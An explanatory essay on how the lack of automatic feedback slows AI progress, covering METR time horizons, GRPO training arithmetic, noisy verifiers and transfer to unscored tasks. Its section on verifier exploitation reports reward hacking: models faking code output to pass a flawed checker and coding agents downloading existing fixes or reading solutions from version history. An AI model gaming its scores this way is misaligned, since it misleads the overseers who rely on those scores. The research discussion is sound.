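# How a Lack of Automatic Feedback Slows AI Progress, and How to Estimate the Slowdown

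## What is automatic feedback, and why do AI forecasts depend on it?

Automatic feedback is a score or error signal that an AI system receives quickly and without a person, either in training or while it works on a task. Examples include a failed software test, a stopwatch reading, and a proof checker's rejection of a faulty step. Such signals are plentiful in programming and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. They are scarce in much other work, such as choosing a research direction or writing documentation that a newcomer can follow. Most forecasts of AI progress start from trends on tasks that a program can score. To predict when AI will be able to do other tasks, a forecaster has to estimate how far it lags on them, which is hard to measure without such a score.

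Consider two jobs of similar length, perhaps sixteen hours each for a skilled researcher: making a program run faster, and designing a useful test of an AI system. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, has set AI models to work on both. (The sixteen hours come from METR in the case of the speed task and are only a supposition in the case of the test.)

For the speed task, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. But contestants find out quickly that an idea has failed, because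 they only have to change the code, run it and check the training time.

For the other task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do, and its own researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR rated designs from the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation design can't be scored by timing it. Somebody who knows the field has to read it, perhaps try it on a few models, and decide whether the results would be worth having, and a colleague may well disagree.

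A scoring function is a program that scores an attempt at a task without human judgment. In the speedrun, it is little more than a timer and a check that the trained model is good enough. "Verifier" is a broader term for anything that judges whether an attempt is correct, such as a scoring function, a proof checker, a trained model or a person. The evaluation task therefore has a verifier, METR's staff, but no scoring function.

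### Where feedback acts

Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program supplies the scores, researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), said that an AI can practise a task this way if it can start afresh, make a great many attempts, and have them rewarded automatically. The speed task meets these conditions, but the evaluation task does not, because METR's staff could not realistically read a million drafts. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is.

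Feedback can also arrive after training, while the model is doing a job. The systems that matter most here are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run a command, read the output and decide what to do next. An agent on the speed task can time every version of its code and keep the fastest. The model itself need not change, because the agent is using better information about its progress. Agents use this information heavily when it is available. In RE-Bench, a METR set of AI research tasks, agents can run the scoring function whenever they like. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reports that they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

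A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. Evaluators use the grades to compare systems, and the agent doesn't need to see them. They prefer to grade with a program because it is fast and they can reuse it on every new model.

METR's *Research Update* describes an experiment of this sort. METR gave an agent 18 real requests for fixes and features from two large open-source software projects, then graded its code with tests that the original developers had written. METR hid those tests from the agent, mainly to make cheating harder, but this also meant that the agent worked without a score. It could write its own tests but couldn't know whether they matched the real ones. METR's researchers later read a sample of the submissions and judged whether a project could accept the code as it stood, which no program could have determined.

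A task can therefore have feedback in one place and lack it in another:

| Task | Score in training | Score during the attempt | Automatic grade afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster, with a timer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing software, tests hidden from the agent | Yes, on similar problems | No | Yes |
| Fixing software, tests visible, a person decides whether to accept it | Yes, on similar problems | Yes | No |
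| Designing a useful evaluation | Little or none | No | No |

Hidden tests get a "yes" under training because a model can learn from thousands of related problems whose solutions a trainer can check using information the solver lacks, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition. The model can then attempt a new problem without receiving a score. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes this kind of collection from a single problem that comes with its own tests.

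An agent getting no feedback and an evaluator having no automatic grade affect a measurement differently, though they are easy to confuse because a task like evaluation design lacks both. If an evaluator hides the tests but still grades with them, the agent loses information and the standard stays the same, so any fall in the success rate is a fair measure of how much that information helped. If a person's verdict replaces the tests, the standard changes. A reviewer looks for readable code and proper documentation, which the tests don't check, so the success rate can fall even though the agent has done nothing differently. In METR's experiment, the agent's work was identical under both standards because the researchers and the tests graded the same submissions.

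Such a drop is not evidence that the agent suffered from the lack of a score while it worked, so the difference between the two graders does not measure the value of feedback during an attempt. The drop could still be related to feedback in training. METR points out that a test can hardly capture the quality of documentation, and that training on automatic scores might be expected to leave models weaker at whatever the scores miss.

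### Degrees of checkability

The table's yes and no are a simplification. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result follows real quality closely, with little noise;
- the score ranks solutions, so that partial progress counts.

Cost matters too, because a check that is fast but expensive still limits the number of tries.

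The speed task does well on this list, but noise makes its feedback less reliable than it might seem. METR started six models from an already highly tuned version of the speedrun and allowed each run up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus-4.1 turned out, on careful checking, to be random noise. The real improvements, from GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.8, were about 1% and 1.5%. When the remaining gains are that small, an agent that keeps whichever version ran fastest will sometimes keep one that was fastest only by chance.

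A timer also measures only part of what people want from a faster program. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes another of METR's tasks, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. The task is to speed up a tool that replays past trades, using custom code for graphics chips, "while preserving all functionality". A timer can't check whether the tool still works, so without tests, a program that does nothing would get the best score.

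The evaluation task is partly checkable. METR's ratings rank the designs, so partial progress counts, and an agent could make some progress alone by running its draft on two or three models and noticing that all of them score full marks. More generally, Kim notes that agents can build their own checks for parts of a problem. But the agent can't use such checks to determine whether its design is useful, because that judgment takes an expert's time and may differ from one expert to the next.

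People can also make a task easier to check by preparing a way to check it in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key, which reduces checking a hard math problem to comparing two numbers, and a thorough set of test cases, which saves someone from reading the code. This preparation can take a lot of work, and for some questions it isn't possible. Wei observes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the public would take years.

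### The forecasting problem

To forecast, one needs a quantity to extend into the future, and METR's time horizon has become the usual choice. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs the AI on each task several times, and fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

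p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon about fivefold, and Lifland and Jurkovic use this finding in their forecast.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI takes, and the AI typically finishes several times faster than a person would. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

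The doubling time is the time it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double. If it is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) over m months, so a modest change in D goes a long way. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over one year that is the difference between roughly tenfold and seventeenfold growth. (METR's set of tasks changed again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported.)

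The tasks behind this trend are much more like the speedrun than like evaluation design. METR describes the tasks in its standard suite as self-contained, with "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated", and warns that most jobs are not like that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a selection effect in which a benchmark that admits only tasks a machine can mark fills up with clear-cut ones. The same limit applies to a second trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

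People disagree about how much this matters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin rejects that judgment in *Against the METR graph*, citing METR's own admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong. If ability on tasks without automatic scoring follows ability on scored tasks after a delay, the trend is still informative, provided that someone can estimate the delay.

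The feedback gap is the delay, in months of AI progress, between AI reaching a level of performance on tasks with automatic feedback and reaching it on otherwise similar tasks without it. If AI reached some level in January on tasks with automatic feedback and in July on tasks without it, the gap would be six months. Lifland and Jurkovic included a feedback gap in their 2025 forecast, with median guesses ranging from three to about eighteen months. They first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added months for each way real work at an AI company is harder, including missing feedback.

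Comparing two tasks isolates the effect of feedback only if the tasks are otherwise similar. The speedrun and the evaluation task also differ in the knowledge they require and in how clearly anyone can state the goal, so a delay estimated by comparing them would have several causes. A cleaner experiment would run the speedrun twice, once with the clock and once without. Real work has further difficulties that need their own corrections. METR mentions the background knowledge that an established employee has and a new hire lacks, and the need to deal with other people. A forecaster who includes these in the feedback gap and then adds months for them separately has counted them twice.

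The delay may not stay the same over time. Based on its software experiment, METR thought AI might be improving at hard-to-score goals about as fast as at scored ones, but from a lower starting point. In that case, a fixed delay works for any date. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which would mean a delay measured last year is already too short.

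## How does an automatic score speed up training?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a model using scores from a program, which compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. In the earlier method it replaced, people rated a model's answers, a second model learned to imitate the ratings, and the second model's scores guided the training. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), traces the newer method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. In a review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that the method had become a standard stage of training by the end of 2025, and that models trained this way had begun to break problems into intermediate calculations spontaneously.

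### One training step

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of GRPO into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating.

Suppose the problem is a programming exercise. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. The scoring function runs the tests and gives 1 to an attempt that passes and 0 to one that fails. Say two pass. The group's average score is then 0.25 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. The algorithm uses these to compute an "advantage" for each attempt:

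advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the two passing attempts more likely and the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The same advantage applies to every word of an attempt, so if a passing attempt took a wrong turn and recovered, training reinforces the wrong turn too.

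Rare successes count for more. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail scores, the advantage of a passing attempt is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. In a group of eight attempts, a passing attempt gets +2.65 if it is the only one to pass, but only +0.38 if seven pass.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group, however much computing went into it. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

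| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Most information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 92% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 43% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 bits |

At a 1% success rate, a developer generates about 13 groups, or roughly 100 attempts, to get one group that changes the model. Some developers discard the uniform groups before the update, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this doesn't save the compute used to generate them. Keeping them weakens the update, which averages over the whole batch. In one setup for training agents, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of the batch carried no signal, which would weaken the update by about 40%.

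*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training and found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Weaker models also fail more problems, which must account for some of the correlation.

In effect, the method concentrates training on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a natural curriculum. Once a model passes a task nearly every time, it learns as little from that task as from an impossible one, so developers have to supply harder tasks, each with its own scoring function.

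Scores that give partial credit help with this. Eight attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun would almost never all take the same time, so there would nearly always be differences to compare, though some of the variation would be timing noise.

### How much a score can teach

The last column of the table comes from information theory. A pass/fail result is most informative when it is hardest to predict. For a success rate p, the most it can carry, in bits, is

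H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries one bit of information when the success rate is 50%. At 1%, failure is expected, and the average result carries only about 0.08 bits. The formula doesn't include the length of the attempt, so at the same success rate, an agent that works for a week and gets one result at the end receives no more information than a model that answers in a sentence.

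The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this formula to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Pretraining reveals the right token every time, which provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. At a probability of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times what a pass/fail result provides at a 1% success rate. Patel adds that if each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computing, most of the training needed to make an untrained model competent happens at success rates where pass/fail scores provide almost no information.

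Attempts are also long, so the model gets little information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noted that DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, depending on the version, and so gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed that software tasks of an hour or two would take a million tokens per attempt. Pretraining offers about three bits per token. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. He stressed that his figures compare upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth much more than others.

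This accounting makes it surprising that scored tasks have improved fastest. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren (2026) finds it even more surprising that large gains can appear within ten updates. Beren speculates that the single bit from a test is entirely about whether the model completed the task, while nearly all the information in pretraining is about details that don't affect this. As support, Beren notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts word by word supplies far more bits from the same text but works less well. Patel concedes a similar point about the value of the bits.

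The explanation seems plausible, and it fits with how much reinforcement learning depends on the model's starting ability. A few bits of well-targeted information can improve a model that already succeeds occasionally, but they couldn't teach it a language. In the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyse, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Developers therefore often train the model on examples of the kind of work they want before starting reinforcement learning, partly to raise its success rate above zero.

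The same arithmetic applies to human scoring, since an expert's pass or fail also carries at most one bit. But a method that gets so little information from each attempt needs a great many attempts, which makes human judgment impractical. If an expert took half an hour to judge an evaluation design, a million judgments would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. With enough machines, a program can run a million short tests in an afternoon.

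This price advantage should shrink as tasks get longer. An hour of an expert's time is cheap compared with the thousands of dollars that METR allowed for each speedrun attempt. For a developer training on month-long projects, human grading might add little to the total cost. It would still be slower and less consistent than grading by a program, and the developer would get very few bits of information per dollar either way.

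Researchers disagree about how quickly the returns to this kind of training diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are limited. If Ord is right, the lead that training has given to scored tasks may grow more slowly from now on.

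### What random errors cost

So far the verifier has been perfect. If it instead gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e, a correct attempt passes with probability 1 − e and an incorrect one with probability e. The difference between these probabilities shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, but the random variation in the scores stays as large as before, so averaging it out takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many attempts. That is about 2.8 times as many at 20% error and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, so no number of attempts is enough.

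Real verifiers rarely err equally in both directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the signal is then multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, a quantity other researchers call J. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.5. If those errors were random, training would take about four times as many attempts with the judge as with a perfect verifier, and about 1.25 times as many with the rule-based checker.

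These multiples are for problems that the model solves about half the time, and noise slows training far more on hard problems. Suppose the model succeeds on 1% of attempts and the verifier misjudges a random 10%. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 are correct and 9 of those pass, but 99 of the 990 incorrect attempts also pass, so 11 out of 12 passes are false. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives a multiple of about 15 for this case, compared with 1.6 for a problem the model solves half the time. A verifier that is good enough for easy exercises may therefore be nearly useless on problems at the limit of the model's ability, where developers most want to train.

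In experiments, models have often tolerated noise better than these numbers might imply. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting the test results. When they inverted the results for a whole group at a time, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the uncorrupted run at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At error rates of 40% and above, it dropped substantially. The runs were probably long enough for slower learning to catch up, in which case the final score would not reflect most of the slowdown.

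The effect also depended on which results the researchers corrupted. Inverting every result in a group reverses the comparisons inside it, but the good groups outweigh an occasional bad one. Inverting only 10% of individual results lowered performance by 3.6 points. A false pass in a group of failures gets the full +2.65, with no genuine success in that group to offset it.

Rad and colleagues argue that random noise changes how fast a model learns but not its final result, as long as J is above zero. In their experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose with training when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed, or when training includes the penalty that many developers use to keep a model close to its starting point.

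One set of results doesn't fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its score on a common benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely vanished on a newer test. One possible explanation is that the benchmark was in Qwen's pretraining data, since the model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their openings. The question is unresolved and affects much of the research in this area, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

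### How models learn to exploit a verifier

Systematic errors in a verifier are more dangerous than random ones, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately flawed verifier. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and inventing the output. By the end of training, it got 0.6% of the sums right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate verifier.

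This happens because the training update depends only on the score, so it treats an earned pass the same as an accidental one. When an attempt containing "python" passes in a group of failures, it gets a large positive advantage, and the habit behind it becomes more common. Soon the habit is so common that correct sums written in the old way score no better than the other attempts. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage could be total even when the verifier's initial rate of false passes was very low.

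Other flaws did less harm. When the magic word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution and still did the arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because once nearly every attempt passes, there is little left to learn from. Wrongly rejecting good answers mostly delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. In one case, the checker rejected answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

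Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designer didn't intend and that doesn't achieve the task's purpose. Developers of coding agents often run into it. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model trained partly on repairing software, describes agents that downloaded a file already containing the fix from the original project. The developers built a separate agent to look for such loopholes and kept closing them until it found no more. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training tasks in advance and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run. One widely used collection had left the solution in the project's version history.

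Models do not exploit every flaw in a score. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems whose tests were too lenient, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow. A lenient test lets some mistakes pass but may not offer a simple trick that works every time. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They note that almost all of this evidence comes from small models and short problems.

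Repairing scores matters as much to a forecaster as the hacking does. A task with an automatic score may still need weeks of engineering before the score is safe to train on, and more as the model gets better at finding flaws the engineers missed. Some of the seemingly natural advantage of programming and mathematics comes from the accumulation of this work, which people could in principle do for other fields.

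### Testing the verifier's law

In July 2025, Wei proposed the "verifier's law", under which training gets easier in proportion to how checkable a task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The training arithmetic explains why each of Wei's five conditions helps. Agreement about what counts as a good solution gives the verifier something definite to measure. Fast checks and checks that can run in parallel make it practical to collect the many results that training needs when each provides only one bit. Low noise keeps J near one, and scores that rank partial progress let training learn from groups in which every attempt would otherwise count as a failure.

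Wei's law is imprecise, though. Wei gives no unit for checkability or ease of training, so nobody can test whether one is proportional to the other. If we measure checkability by the random error in the score, and ease of training by how few attempts are needed, the two aren't proportional. Cutting the error from 40% to 20% divides the number of attempts needed by nine, while cutting it from 20% to zero divides it by less than three. A model also has nothing to learn from on a perfectly checkable task if it never succeeds.

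Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check, and AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, as Wei says, so there is no comparable record of progress on them. AI may have improved more slowly on hard-to-check tasks, or people may not have measured its progress.

A more serious problem is that developers choose what to train on. Karpathy's version of the law is that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while language models automate what people can verify. By the spring of 2026, Karpathy had added economics to it, because expected revenue influences which tasks the leading companies include in reinforcement learning (Karpathy, 2026). *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written summary that Karpathy published, gives a rough formula in which spikes in capability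 depend on the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. It also suggests that GPT-4 may have improved at chess because its training data included more chess games. Karpathy said the account was still not fully satisfying.

Programs can be checked automatically, but programming is also lucrative and close to the daily work of the people who build the models. If models improve faster at programming than at, say, writing documentation, a forecaster who attributes the whole difference to automatic feedback will overestimate its effect. These causes are hard to separate, since companies invest in programming partly because training works well there. It would help to look at fields that are easy to check but that developers have neglected. The summary advises founders of new companies to look for such fields, which assumes that models still underperform in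 them. If they do, automatic checking is not enough by itself to make models good at a task.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the most striking example of a field where work can be checked automatically, because proof checkers are among the most reliable verifiers available. The main proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Writing proofs in Lean used to be slow, specialised work. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians could leave this work to AI by September 2026, and some were using Lean to establish priority for a theorem before writing a readable account of it.

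Results came quickly in the second half of the year. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of its Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, states that certain zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude failed to prove it but improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of those zeros that lie on that line. A few weeks later, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof took 11 days of largely autonomous work and contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the achievement was translating their proof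 into a form a computer could check. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to previously unsolved problems, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem using Claude*.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result of about six weeks of work with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed that the proof was valid and rested on no unproven assumptions, and several independently written checkers also accepted it. Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reported that Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic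 relative of the P versus NP problem.

All this is what we would expect from Wei's law, and it shows that automatic checking can take AI past human experts in at least one demanding field. It is harder to say how much of the progress came from checkable training. An agent writing Lean also gets feedback during the task, because it can test each step as it works. AI companies have also given mathematics a lot of attention. And Alpöge chose the approach, which was to adapt a 1969 proof of a similar statement about simpler objects, and found a replacement for a technique that doesn't work on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude then supplied crucial steps, and by Alpöge's account Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

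Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the intended one, as the reviewers did for the Riemann hypothesis. Training may involve thousands of statements, so mistakes get through, and a model can pass by proving something trivial. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and others that nobody could prove.

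Lean also doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the argument. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits to not understanding all of it. Counting lines is easy to automate, and Claude shortened the Lean proof by more than 99% within days. There is no such score for how well the proof is explained to specialists, and mathematicians are still working on explaining it. They have had about two weeks, which is too short to show a lag.

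## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Transfer occurs when training on tasks with automatic feedback also improves a model's performance on tasks without it. For example, if practice at checkable proofs also makes a model better at explaining proofs, developers don't have to invent a way to score explanations. The size of the feedback gap depends largely on how much transfer occurs.

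Suppose, for simplicity, that all progress comes from training on scored tasks, and that a fraction τ of each month's gain carries over to unscored ones. A level that takes L months to reach on scored tasks then takes L/τ months on unscored ones, so the gap is

gap = L × (1/τ − 1)

If AI takes a year of training on scored tasks to reach a given level, the gap is zero with full transfer, three months if τ is 0.8, and twelve months if τ is 0.5. With no transfer, AI doesn't reach that level in an unscored field until somebody builds a verifier for that field. With partial transfer, the gap grows as the target gets harder. Real gaps should be smaller, because pretraining also improves unscored work and developers have found partial substitutes for a scoring function.

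### Why transfer might or might not happen

Long projects with a checkable result include many steps that nobody checks individually. When Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, no program scored its plan for dividing the work into intermediate theorems. A model that trains on many such projects should get better at planning, because bad plans lower its success rate even if nobody checks them. The final score on a longer project depends on more of these unscored decisions.

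Some habits also seem useful for every kind of task. Kim argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems pushes a model to represent internally whether its work so far is correct, since it scores higher if it notices a mistake and goes back. A model that can notice a bad step in a proof might also notice one in a business plan.

Skills learned on checkable tasks may not carry over, because an agent with a score can succeed by trying many versions and keeping the best, without predicting which will score highest. Training on such successes may mainly strengthen the habit of generating and testing variations, which helps little in designing an evaluation.

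Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic overall but has doubts on this point. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, he was 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Naam is more sceptical, and thinks work inside AI companies already shows benchmark results failing to carry over. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as very intelligent but very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it is consistent with incomplete transfer.

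### Experiments on writing, conversation and research judgment

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested several small open models that had learned to reason on mathematics, including versions of DeepSeek-R1. The tests consisted of three collections of user requests and one of creative writing, graded mostly by language models. On average, the mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points below models of similar size that the researchers had trained directly on about 7,500 real user requests. Training on mathematics was clearly much less effective than training on user requests, but a comparison between differently trained models can't show whether the mathematics helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

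*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared models with and without the long reasoning that this kind of training encourages, and found that reasoning barely improved writing. It raised Qwen3-30B's score on a competition mathematics exam, AIME 2025, from 24.6% to 73.9%, but its score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, only from 78.2 to 79.1. In two other pairs of models, reasoning raised the WritingBench score by 0.6 and 0.2 points. The writing scores had less room to rise than the AIME scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because scores on an easier mathematics test, MATH-500, started higher than the writing scores and still rose by 6.6 to 9.6 points.

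Liu and colleagues then had another language model label what the models did as they reasoned. On mathematics, the models often verified their answers and backtracked, which helped, but on writing they mostly planned and rarely checked their drafts. This is a problem for Kim's argument, because the models could catch errors but rarely tried to do so outside mathematics.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test in *Where and What to Reward?* They gave separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model fresh from pretraining, the same amount of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on competition mathematics and scored against an answer key. Another was trained on open-ended chat requests and scored by a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people like. A third was trained on the mathematics problems but scored by the preference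 model. The last two columns show results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are tests of open-ended conversation graded by a larger language model.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

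Practising mathematics against an answer key produced 45% of the AlpacaEval improvement that direct practice at chat produced, and 71% of the Arena-Hard improvement. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 43% and 59%. So a lot of the improvement carried over, but far from all of it. More checkable data didn't seem to help, since a model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Scores were lower throughout when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader, but chat training still scored well ahead.

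These shares probably overstate transfer in more advanced models. A model that has only been pretrained can learn easy things from almost any further training, such as answering the request and then stopping. This might also explain why chat practice raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics practice did.

Transfer also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other areas, one got better while the other got worse. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's solutions to each question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, although about 13% of its answers after training used a strategy missing from its 16 earlier attempts at that question.

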